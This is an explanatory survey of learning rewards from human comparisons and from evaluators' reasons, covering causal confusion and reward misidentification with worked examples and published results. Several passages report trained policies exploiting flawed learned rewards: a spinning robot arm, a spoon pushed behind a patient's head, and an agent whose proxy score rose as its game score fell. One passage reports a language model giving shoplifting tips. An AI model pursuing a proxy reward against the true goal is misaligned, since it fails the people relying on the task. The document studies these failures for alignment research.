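# Asking evaluators why they prefer a trajectory: reasons, marks and language corrections in reward learning

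## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what an evaluator can add

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most of what people want from a robot has no such score, and writing one by hand is hard. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn where its owners want things put away and which behaviours they want it to avoid.

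In preference-based reward learning, an evaluator (a person, or a program standing in for one) watches two recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function to many such picks, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise that reward. Developers use the same method to tune language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

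When an evaluator only picks the trajectory they prefer, the comparison doesn't record why, so the fitted reward can favour something the evaluator never cared about. Several research groups have therefore had evaluators add a reason, by pointing out a feature, a moment or a region of the picture, or by giving a sentence of explanation. It is less clear whether these reasons make the learned reward match what people want more closely or only make learning quicker.

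### The training loop

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm at a table with a large red box and a small blue one. The robot's owner wants a box big enough to store toys.

A *state* is a description of the arm and its surroundings at one moment, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles and box positions. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *policy* is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps each state to an action. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a short piece of one. A *feature* is a measurable property of a state, action or trajectory, such as the size of the lifted box or the speed of the arm. The *reward model* is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a number. Its parameters are learned from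 the evaluator's answers.

Training goes round in a loop:

1. The policy moves the arm for a while, and the computer records the trajectories.
2. The software cuts out pairs of segments and shows them to the evaluator, who picks one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. An optimiser adjusts the reward model until its scores agree as well as possible with the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much as it can of the reward model's output. The changed policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

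The modern form of this loop dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Earlier work had learned from comparisons, mostly in small problems with hand-made features; Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks. Their evaluators, mainly contractors given a sentence or two of instructions, watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. In simulated robotics, policies trained with 700 answers per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 answers. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task without a ready-made reward, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

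It is important to keep collecting comparisons as the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some of the resulting policies avoided losing points but never scored, which led to extremely long rallies.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, found that an updated version of the 2017 method performed worse than a successor called PEBBLE on most of their tasks. PEBBLE has the robot explore on its own before the first question, and rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, still use the 2017 method's way of turning answers into a reward, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

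### From picks to numbers

Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) likewise for segment B. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two sums into a probability:

P(evaluator prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))], the logistic function of R(A) − R(B). The probability is 50% when the two sums are equal and approaches 100% as R(A) increases relative to R(B). Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins.

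Fitting the model means choosing parameters that make the evaluator's actual answers probable. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For one pair, with P as above and y = 1 if the evaluator picked A and y = 0 if the evaluator picked B, it is

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

and the optimiser lowers its average over all the pairs. A tie can enter as y = 0.5.

In one pair from the table, the arm reaches for, grips and lifts the large red box in segment A, and does the same with the small blue one in segment B. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the three steps of A at 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and the three steps of B at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.0. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the difference is 1 and P is about 0.73. If the evaluator picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the evaluator picks B, the loss is 1.31. The unexpected answer also has a larger effect on the parameters,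 because the slope of the loss with respect to R(A) has size 0.73 when the evaluator picks B and 0.27 when the evaluator picks A.

The formula is a rough guess about how people choose. It implies that evaluators hardly ever err when the difference in reward is large, so Christiano and colleagues added an assumed 10% chance of a random answer. It also implies that people judge a clip by its total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes instead that people judge a clip by its regret, roughly how far its choices fall short of the best available ones. The regret model predicted real people's preferences better than the summed-reward model. Most methods that ask for reasons still use summed reward.

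### What one answer leaves open

An answer with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information, and only if the learner thought both equally likely. If the learner put them at 73% and 27%, the answer carries about 0.84 bits. Some of that can come from the evaluator's own uncertainty, which carries no information about the reward. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) therefore scores a possible question by the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have in giving it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the company's account of the 2017 work, reports that the backflip took 900 bits of feedback.

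The loss also depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the scores of A change from 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is still 1.5 and the loss stays the same, although the lift no longer earns a higher reward than the other steps. Adding 10 to every step of both segments also leaves the loss unchanged. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this arbitrary offset by rescaling the rewards to an average of zero. Nayak and colleagues note that comparisons do not determine the reward of each step, and add penalties for large rewards and for rewards that jump from one step to the next. These penalties favor small, smooth rewards among the many that fit the comparisons, but provide no information about which rewards the evaluator had in mind.

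More comparisons help if they are varied. A pair in which the arm grips the same box but lifts it differently would give information about which lift the evaluator prefers. But suppose that in every pair the large box is red and the small box is blue. A reward model that scores redness then fits the answers as well as one that scores size, however many comparisons there are, and will choose wrongly when the large box is blue and the small one is red. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) systematically studied this kind of error, called causal confusion. The evaluator knew that size was the reason for their choices, but was asked only which trajectory they preferred.

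### Five ways of saying why

Reward learning can use more than an evaluator's choice between two segments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a general setting in which the learner sends a query and receives a label that gives a hint about the reward, with the comparison of two segments as the most common case. When an evaluator adds an explanation, meaning anything that says why they made the choice, the label includes that explanation as well as the choice.

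**A feature tag** is a choice from a list. For example, an evaluator who prefers the segment with the large red box might tick "size" on a menu of size, colour and speed. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used this method to ask people about driving styles, with seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. Each answer gave the preferred trajectory and the feature most responsible for the preference. Two trajectories and seven features make 14 possible answers, so each answer can carry at most about 3.8 bits, instead of one bit for a preference alone. Nayak and colleagues let evaluators tick several reasons at once, such as safe clearance or a shorter path, and store them as a row of zeros and ones beside the preference.

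The annotation platform in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lets evaluators compare two segments on each attribute in turn, for example speed and stride length. This produces one comparison per attribute, but does not show which attribute decided the overall preference.

**A mark on a moment** picks out time steps. For example, the evaluator scrubs through the clip and ticks the step where the gripper closes on the box. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the record for one comparison has five parts: the two segments, the preference, and for each segment a row of zeros and ones as long as the segment, with a one at every step the evaluator considers important. For the three-step clip above, the row could be 0, 1, 0. This addresses the trouble with sums, since it indicates where in the clip the reward belongs. It does much less to distinguish size from colour, because the box is both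 large and red at the ticked moment.

**A mark on an image region** is a rectangle that the evaluator draws on a frame, here around the large red box. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that should brake, where the trainer points at the stop sign. Each rectangle becomes four numbers: the two coordinates of a corner, a width and a height. Drawing rectangles by hand is tedious, so Guan and colleagues used an object detector to propose the objects, and on the platform of Yuan and colleagues annotators only deselect what is irrelevant. Guan's trainers marked regions while judging single actions as good or bad, not while comparing two trajectories. A rectangle around the red box can rule out the wallpaper and the other box, but it can't show whether the box's size or its colour mattered.

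**A written reason** has no menu. The evaluator types "because it picks up the large box", and the dataset gains a string of text next to the preference. This separates size from colour at once, and it can mention things nobody thought of putting on a list. The price is that somebody has to turn the text into something a loss function can use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a hard problem, given how imprecisely people speak and how much language use differs between cultures. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, hand it to a large language model. One user, comparing two runs of a robot in a corridor, wrote that the better one "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". The model turned this into two entries: distance to humans, high, good; speed, low, good. (The wall got lost, because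 it was not among the features the model had to choose from.)

**A language correction** says how a trajectory should change. For example, the arm lifts the small blue box and the evaluator says "pick a bigger one". The data are one trajectory and one sentence, and no second trajectory is needed. In the experiments in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people watched a single robot motion and gave feedback such as "move farther from the stove". A correction is therefore an explanation that replaces the comparison instead of accompanying it, though it still implies a comparison between what the robot did and what it would have done after the change.

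### Simulated evaluators

Most experiments in this field use a small program instead of a human evaluator. The experimenter takes a task with a known reward function, hides that function from the learner, and writes the program to answer the learner's queries using it. In the simplest version, the program adds up the true reward over each of the two segments and picks the one with the larger sum.

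Saving money is only part of the reason to use a program instead of a human evaluator. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is cheap if done once. But Lee and colleagues ran each combination of algorithm, task and evaluator ten times, which would be tedious for people to label. The better reason is that the experimenter knows the program's true reward and can score the trained policy on it, whereas a person's true reward is unknown.

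The program may be too accurate to stand in for a human evaluator, so Lee and colleagues built flawed ones. One picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, one gives more weight to the end of the clip, and another reverses 10% of its answers. A fourth skips pairs in which neither segment is any good, and a fifth declares a tie when the sums are close. Skips and ties did little harm and sometimes helped, but wrong answers often did serious harm. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses scripted evaluators with the same kind of noise, at levels that alter 16% and 28% of the labels.

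The 2017 comparison of such programs with people was fairly encouraging. In the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On one task they were more useful, because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright. On the Atari games, people often did about as well as a program giving 40% fewer labels. Yuan and colleagues are more sceptical, and point to later work that found high rates of disagreement between scripted and human labels. Since then, some researchers have used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, as the evaluator, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). This also saves human labour, but the model has no access to the true reward, so the experimenter does not set the mistakes it makes.

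A simulated evaluator can also produce reasons, and these give the learner more information than they seem to, because they are computed from the true reward. In the simulations of Basu and colleagues, the program multiplies each feature's weight in the true reward by how much the two trajectories differ on that feature, then selects the feature with the largest product. Suppose size has weight 2, colour 0 and speed 0.5, and the trajectories differ by 1 in size, 1 in colour and 0.4 in speed. The products are 2, 0 and 0.2, so the program selects size. In a noisy version, the probability of selecting a feature grows exponentially with its product. At a noise setting of 1, the program selects size 77% of the time, speed 13% and colour 10%. The simulated people of Yang and colleagues work in much the same way, but they compare the trajectory with the best possible one and then draw a prewritten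 sentence about the selected feature.

The program takes its reason from the same weights that produced its choice, so apart from the noise, the reason cannot be wrong. People have no such table of weights to consult, and a method that does well with the program's reasons has not yet been tested on human ones.

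## Causal confusion, reward misidentification, and the case for asking why

Asking evaluators for reasons takes time, so it matters how often comparisons alone lead to a bad reward, and what is wrong with the reward when they do. Causal confusion is a fault in the learned reward, and reward misidentification is what researchers observe when a policy trains on a faulty reward.

The evaluator's true reward depends on features x and not on distractor features z, but the reward model usually receives both as input. *Causal confusion* means that the learned reward depends on z, or that it depends on x in a way that matches the true reward only on the training data. A simple test for dependence on z, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets out for language models, is to change only z and check that the score stays the same. A reward model that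 gives an answer a higher score for padding fails this test. The idea of causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), which dealt with programs that copy an expert's actions. Such a program can mistake something that merely accompanies an action for its cause.

Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has a low error on held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it with reinforcement learning does badly under the true reward. Causal confusion is the usual suspected cause, though the definition doesn't require it. The reward model may, for instance, lack access to something the evaluator cares about. Causal confusion can also be harmless. If every large box the robot ever meets is red, a reward for redness never leads to a wrong choice.

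### Neighbouring failures

An overfitted reward model does well on the comparisons it was trained on and badly on new ones from the same source. Held-out comparisons expose this, and the usual remedies are more data or a smaller model. But a misidentified reward does well on held-out comparisons too, because their trajectories come from the same process as the training trajectories and contain the same coincidences.

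Goal misgeneralisation is a failure that occurs even though the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level, although the reward function gave it nothing for doing so. With a misidentified reward, by contrast, the policy behaves badly because training rewarded that behaviour.

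The boundary is harder to draw when people supply the feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, which gave detailed tips when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Training may have included few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fitted all the feedback. But the labellers had been told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. Reward misidentification can also be seen as correct feedback followed by bad generalisation, since the evaluator's comparisons are right and it is the reward model, not the policy, that generalises badly.

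Handwritten rewards can also be wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) constructed nine such rewards, including a traffic reward that penalises acceleration too lightly. People can read and correct a formula like this more easily than the weights of a neural network. Broader definitions of reward hacking cover both handwritten and learned rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) uses the term whenever optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward leads to poor performance under the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also requires the optimised policy to earn less true reward than some base policy. Under these definitions, reward misidentification is reward hacking with a substitute that was learned from data and looked fine on held-out data.

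*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early example. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game plummeted.

### The spoon behind the head

In the simulated Feeding task of Tien and colleagues, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. Let d be the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, in centimetres, along a front-to-back line through the head, so that d is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind the mouth. Leaving aside the terms for food and force, the true reward for position is −|d|, but the reward model learned something closer to d itself.

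| Spoon position | d | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | +10 | −10 | +10 |

The two formulas give the same values in front of the face. Few training trajectories, if any, went behind the head, so hardly any comparison could distinguish the formulas. The learned reward correctly scored feeding the patient above spilling food, but it scored moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head above both.

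This meets the definition of reward misidentification, since the model got 97.6% of held-out comparisons right and still produced a poor policy. It isn't overfitting, because accuracy on the training comparisons was only slightly higher, at 98.7%. The policy followed its reward, which rules out goal misgeneralisation, and nobody wrote the reward by hand. The case also shows why the definition of causal confusion needs its second half, because the reward model used a causal feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, but got the relation wrong.

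### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

Tien and colleagues posted their study in 2022 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023. Besides Feeding, the main tasks were Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target, and Itch Scratching, where a robot must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then generated 324 trajectories by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A noiseless simulated evaluator labelled every possible pair, giving 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a small neural network to these comparisons and trained a new policy on its output for a million steps. The held-out test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

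In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true reward. Policy results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 0.100 / 0.827 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 0.603 / 0.990 |
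| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 0.013 / 0.970 |

A low success rate doesn't by itself show that the learned reward is bad, because reinforcement learning is unreliable and may have failed to find the behaviour that the reward scores highest. The third column rules this out. If training had failed in that way, the good policy would have scored higher than the bad one under the learned reward. In all three tasks the bad policy scored higher, so the algorithm did find behaviour with a high learned reward, but that behaviour was bad.

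HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal has to run, shows the opposite pattern. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was 191 for the new policy and 816 for the good policy. This ranking is correct, so Tien and colleagues attribute the poor result to policy training. They think the HalfCheetah reward was easier to learn because it depends essentially on forward speed alone.

All 52,326 comparisons describe the same 324 trajectories, and more comparisons among them add no new spoon movements. More data did sometimes help. As the dataset grew from 40 to 120 to 324 trajectories, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% to 60.3%, while in Itch Scratching it barely moved from zero. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7 between the middle and largest datasets.

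### What makes the learned reward worse

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, not on rotation speed. But states with fast rotation had slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. That weight was enough to make the policy spin because the arm can rotate far faster than it did in any training trajectory. Removing all the distractor features from the input improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to how many were left in. In Feeding, removing them had no apparent benefit, as expected when the main error concerns a causal feature.

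Making the reward model larger did not reliably fix the problem. Performance improved steadily with model size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, it rose at first, then fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the states used to compute it. The larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the states in the comparison data (0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on the states the policy visited in reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

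Label noise had a similar effect. An evaluator who chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, yet the resulting policies were far worse than with perfect labels, even though held-out accuracy was as high or higher. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. Adding more noisy comparisons appeared to make the problem worse, and noise combined with distractors was especially damaging. Skipping pairs of bad trajectories also did harm, though Lee and colleagues had found it mostly harmless, possibly because they kept asking for new comparisons as the policy changed, whereas Tien and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

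Reward models also fail when they lack information the evaluator uses. In one version of Feeding, the evaluator judged what happened to the food, but the reward model received no information about it. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% with full information in the same experiment. A policy with the same limited information but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

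Itch Scratching was also hard because a scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact, and limited force, all at once. Full information, perfect labels, more data, a bigger network and the removal of distractors did not produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once the experimenters added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network settles on simple correlations with a few variables before it learns a relation among many.

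### Coverage and repeated questions

The policies went wrong in states that the comparisons did not cover, so Tien and colleagues tried to keep them out of such states. They trained a second network to tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones and subtracted a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward. This made the results worse, because the penalty was itself a learned function and the policy exploited its errors too.

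Tien and colleagues also tried asking for new comparisons as training went on. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with the old ones and with each other, and updated the reward model and the policy. A spinning arm would then appear in the comparisons and get a low rank. Even so, the policies stayed poor while held-out error stayed very low. This is weaker evidence than the main result. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and still recommend better coverage and interactive questioning to separate causal features from their correlates. Christiano and colleagues got good policies by asking for comparisons throughout training, but this experiment shows that repeated questioning isn't always enough.

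The choice of trajectories didn't explain the failures either. In Reacher, policies were similar or worse when the trajectories came from successive stages of an expert's training instead of from adding random actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that every method of collecting preference data was prone to causal confusion, though it appears to be summarizing the study's first version.

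### The argument in five premises

The case for explanations starts from these failures. Hwang and colleagues, for example, describe reasons as the causal signal that comparisons lack. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Comparisons leave several rewards tied.
2. A true reason separates them.
3. Evaluators can give true reasons.
4. The learner can connect the reason to the right part of its input.
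5. No cheaper remedy does as well.

If the first four hold, asking why should reduce causal confusion. Whether it is worth doing depends on the last. Faster learning is a separate benefit, and held-out accuracy curves can't distinguish the two because misidentified rewards also do well on held-out comparisons. The relevant evidence is either performance on a shifted test, where the experimenter breaks a correlation that held in training, or the true reward of the trained policy.

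Comparisons can leave several rewards tied, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an unlimited supply can determine the reward of every step that could possibly occur. This requires the evaluator to compare all possible pieces of trajectory, of any length, and to err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The rate of errors shows how much better one piece is than another. If the evaluator picks A over B 73% of the time, A is worth 1 more than B, whereas a perfectly consistent evaluator reveals only that A is better.

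Ties therefore come from the limited comparisons people actually collect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state that the effects of features can be separated only if every combination of them has some chance of appearing. No amount of data can separate two features that always occur together, and separating two that nearly always do takes a great deal of it.

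They demonstrated the harm from correlated training features using language model answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The true reward gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions the rest. When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, reward models got 69.3% of comparisons right on an ordinary test set and 64.5% on one where the scores were negatively correlated. At a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell to 67.6% and 57.8%, a drop of only 1.7 points on the ordinary test but 6.7 on the other. Both features were causal, as in Feeding, so the models erred in how they used them.

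When several reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, something other than the comparisons determines which one a model learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models that had nearly equal held-out accuracy but differed in their random starting points. Two models whose pretraining on general text began from different random seeds disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different language models. For "the greatest thing ever", one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the other to variations of "Freedom".

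This premise would be false if a practical number of comparisons were regularly enough to make differently initialised reward models give the same scores, even on behaviour unlike the training data.

**A true reason separates the two rewards.** In the example of the large red box and the small blue one, comparisons leave the odds between a reward for size and an equal reward for colour at 1 to 1. If the evaluator also ticks a feature, with the same noise as the simulated evaluator in the previous section, they tick "size" 77% of the time when size is what counts and 10% when colour is. One tick for size moves the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of size, and a second on a similar pair moves them to about 55 to 1.

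*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a parallel problem in learning from demonstrations. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee might pass a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been busy keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, a feature affects the demonstrations through the product of its weight in the reward and the person's attention to it. If attention is zero, any weight fits the demonstrations. The robot therefore says which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a user study, people who received these explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people without guidance.

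But a true reason can still leave a tie. When an evaluator in Feeding truthfully ticks "distance to the mouth", both d and −|d| remain possible. A correction such as "the spoon has gone too far back" would separate them, but only after somebody has seen the spoon go there. The premise would not hold in general if most harmful ties were, like this one, between two ways of using the same feature.

**Evaluators can give true reasons.** This holds by construction for a simulated evaluator, but people have limited attention. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a second paper by the same group (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot chose comparisons that varied the features it was unsure about and told people to focus on those features. In a user study, the targeted questions and the instructions each significantly improved the learned reward. The study doesn't test human reasons, because the explanations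 came from the robot. It does suggest that people overlook features they care about when they aren't prompted, which would make their reasons incomplete.

A direct test would be to vary one feature at a time and check whether people's choices follow the features they named. If the choices regularly followed something else, the premise would be false.

**The learner can connect the reason to the right part of its input.** "It spilled the food" doesn't help a reward model that receives no information about food. "It scratched the itch" describes something that appears in the input only as a combination of positions and forces. Even when the input contains the feature, software still has to match words to it, and that step can fail on its own. *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns rewards from demonstrations and instructions, measures this step separately. A language model predicts which parts of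 the state matter. It did best with clear instructions, and clarifying ambiguous ones beforehand raised its F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and omissions, by 16.9%.

If a learner received true reasons from a simulated evaluator and still relied on the distractor in a shifted test, that would be evidence against this premise.

**No easier remedy works as well as asking why.** The obvious alternative is more varied data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for rationales to find out what they are trying to achieve, but when features are correlated, they recommend deliberately varying them in the data.

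Shah and colleagues point out that to vary the data usefully, somebody has to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter, as the experimenters did when they moved the coin. Asking for reasons requires less foresight from the designer, because an evaluator can say "it got the coin" without having noticed that the coin was always on the right. We would have to measure whether this advantage justifies the extra time it takes evaluators. The premise is wrong if a method without reasons does equally well in shifted tests for the same amount of evaluators' time.

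## Naming the features that decided the choice

A true reason may distinguish between rewards that fit the comparisons equally well. This is easiest to check when someone has already listed the features that might matter. The evaluator then gives a reason by naming a feature from the list, and simple arithmetic shows how much each answer adds.

### What a named feature tells the learner

Basu and colleagues assume a linear reward, meaning the reward is the sum of each feature's value times its weight. The learner can compute the features, but the weights are unknown, so it keeps a set of candidate weights, each with a probability.

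Each answer consists of a preference and a feature, and the learner needs to know how likely both would be under each candidate. For the preference, it uses the Bradley–Terry model with one extra number, the rationality β, which multiplies the difference in reward. At β = 0 the evaluator picks at random, and at a high β they almost never pick the worse trajectory. For the feature, let w_f be the weight of feature f and Δ_f the difference between the two trajectories' totals on it. Then

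P(evaluator names f) = exp(β w_f |Δ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β w_i |Δ_i|)

where the sum runs over all the features on the list, and β can differ from the one for preferences. A simulated evaluator uses this formula to produce an answer. The learner uses it the other way round, to find the weights that make a given answer likely:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(preference | w) × P(feature | w)

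Multiplying the probabilities of the two answers assumes that the answers are independent for any given weights. An evaluator can therefore pick the wrong trajectory by mistake and still give useful information about which feature matters.

When a weight is negative, the formula can make the feature that matters most the least likely to be named. Suppose a passenger hates tailgating (weight −4) and mildly likes speed (weight 1), and two drives differ by 1 on both. At β = 1, the formula gives the passenger less than a 1% chance of naming tailgating. When Basu and colleagues estimate how noisy real people are, they instead take the absolute value of the whole product, which raises that chance to 95%. This version makes more sense, but the name of a feature doesn't show whether more of it is good or bad, so the learner has to get that from the comparison.

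### Size or colour

In the robot arm example, suppose every training pair sets a large red box against a small blue one. The boxes differ by 1 in size and by 1 in colour, and the evaluator always picks the large red box. There are three candidates for the weights, all equally likely at first, and β = 1.

| Weights (size, colour) | Chance of picking the large red box | Chance of naming "size" | Probability after the answer "size" | Chance of picking a large blue box over a small red one |
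|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.655 | 0.982 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| (0, 4) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

The comparison multiplies all three probabilities by 0.982, so after rescaling they are still one third each. More comparisons of the same kind would not change them. The answer "size" multiplies them by 0.982, 0.500 and 0.018. Dividing these factors by their sum, 1.5, gives the fourth column.

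If the colours are swapped, the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one. This is a small example of a shifted test. If the evaluator cares about size, the large blue box is the right choice. Before the evaluator gave a reason, the learner gave that choice a probability of 0.50, the plain average of the last column. The probability rises to about 0.81 after one answer of "size" and about 0.88 after a second. If the evaluator names size once and colour once, the probability of the mixed weights (2, 2) rises to 88%, so even answers that seem to conflict are informative.

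The third and fifth columns are identical. Under this model, one answer of "size" is exactly as informative as one comparison in which the evaluator picks a large blue box over a small red one. A designer who can arrange that comparison has no need to ask why. The comparison may not even require a real blue box. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes learning a reward from preferences over "imagined" trajectories, which are made by sampling feature values, many of them physically implausible. Asking for the feature saves the designer from having to notice that colour and size always go together. But somebody still has to list size and colour as separate features, or the evaluator can't name one without the other.

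### Choosing the pairs, and letting people skip

Basu and colleagues select the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidates w. For each possible answer, they average 1 − P(answer | w) over the candidates, then weight the result by how likely the answer is. With comparisons only, the usual pair of boxes scores 0.04, because all the candidates predict the same choice. Adding the feature question raises the score to 0.52.

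The score increases as answers become less predictable, whether because the learner is unsure of the weights or because the evaluator has no basis for choosing. Two identical trajectories, for example, would get random answers to both questions. With two features, that pair scores 0.75, although the learner would learn nothing from the answers.

That may explain a strange result Basu and colleagues found when they let simulated evaluators answer "I don't know" to the feature question if no feature stood out. The learner then used only the comparison. In tests with one true reward, this option raised the probability of the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016, and the total probability of weights close to the truth from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the selection rule also took possible skips into account, the two figures fell to 0.003 and 0.23, about as bad as not asking for features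 at all. Basu and colleagues suspect that the selection score works badly with this model of skipping.

### Simulated and real drivers

The main simulations used a driving task with a list of seven features, and the learner chose its questions from a pool of 7,000. Basu and colleagues tried 20 true rewards and 0 to 40 questions. With noise-free answers, asking for features gave better results on all four measures: the probability of the true weights, the probability of weights close to them, the similarity between the best guess and the truth, and the true reward lost by driving according to the best guess. The evidence was weakest for similarity (p = 0.02).

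The advantage remained when the simulated evaluators made mistakes. But that experiment used different noise levels for the two methods' comparisons, based on a pilot study, so it doesn't isolate the value of the named features. A cleaner experiment kept the comparisons free of noise and varied only the feature answers. As the answers went from random to perfect, the results rose from the level of comparisons alone to that of a perfect evaluator.

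Basu and colleagues then had ten students with driving experience each answer 20 questions of each kind in the lab, which produced two learned rewards per person. In ten test scenes, the students saw one drive optimised for each reward and chose the one based on feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated that driving as closer to what they wanted. This is good evidence that 20 questions with features are better than 20 without. The study doesn't show that comparisons alone would have stayed wrong, because it didn't break any correlation from training, and it matched the number of questions instead of the time spent answering.

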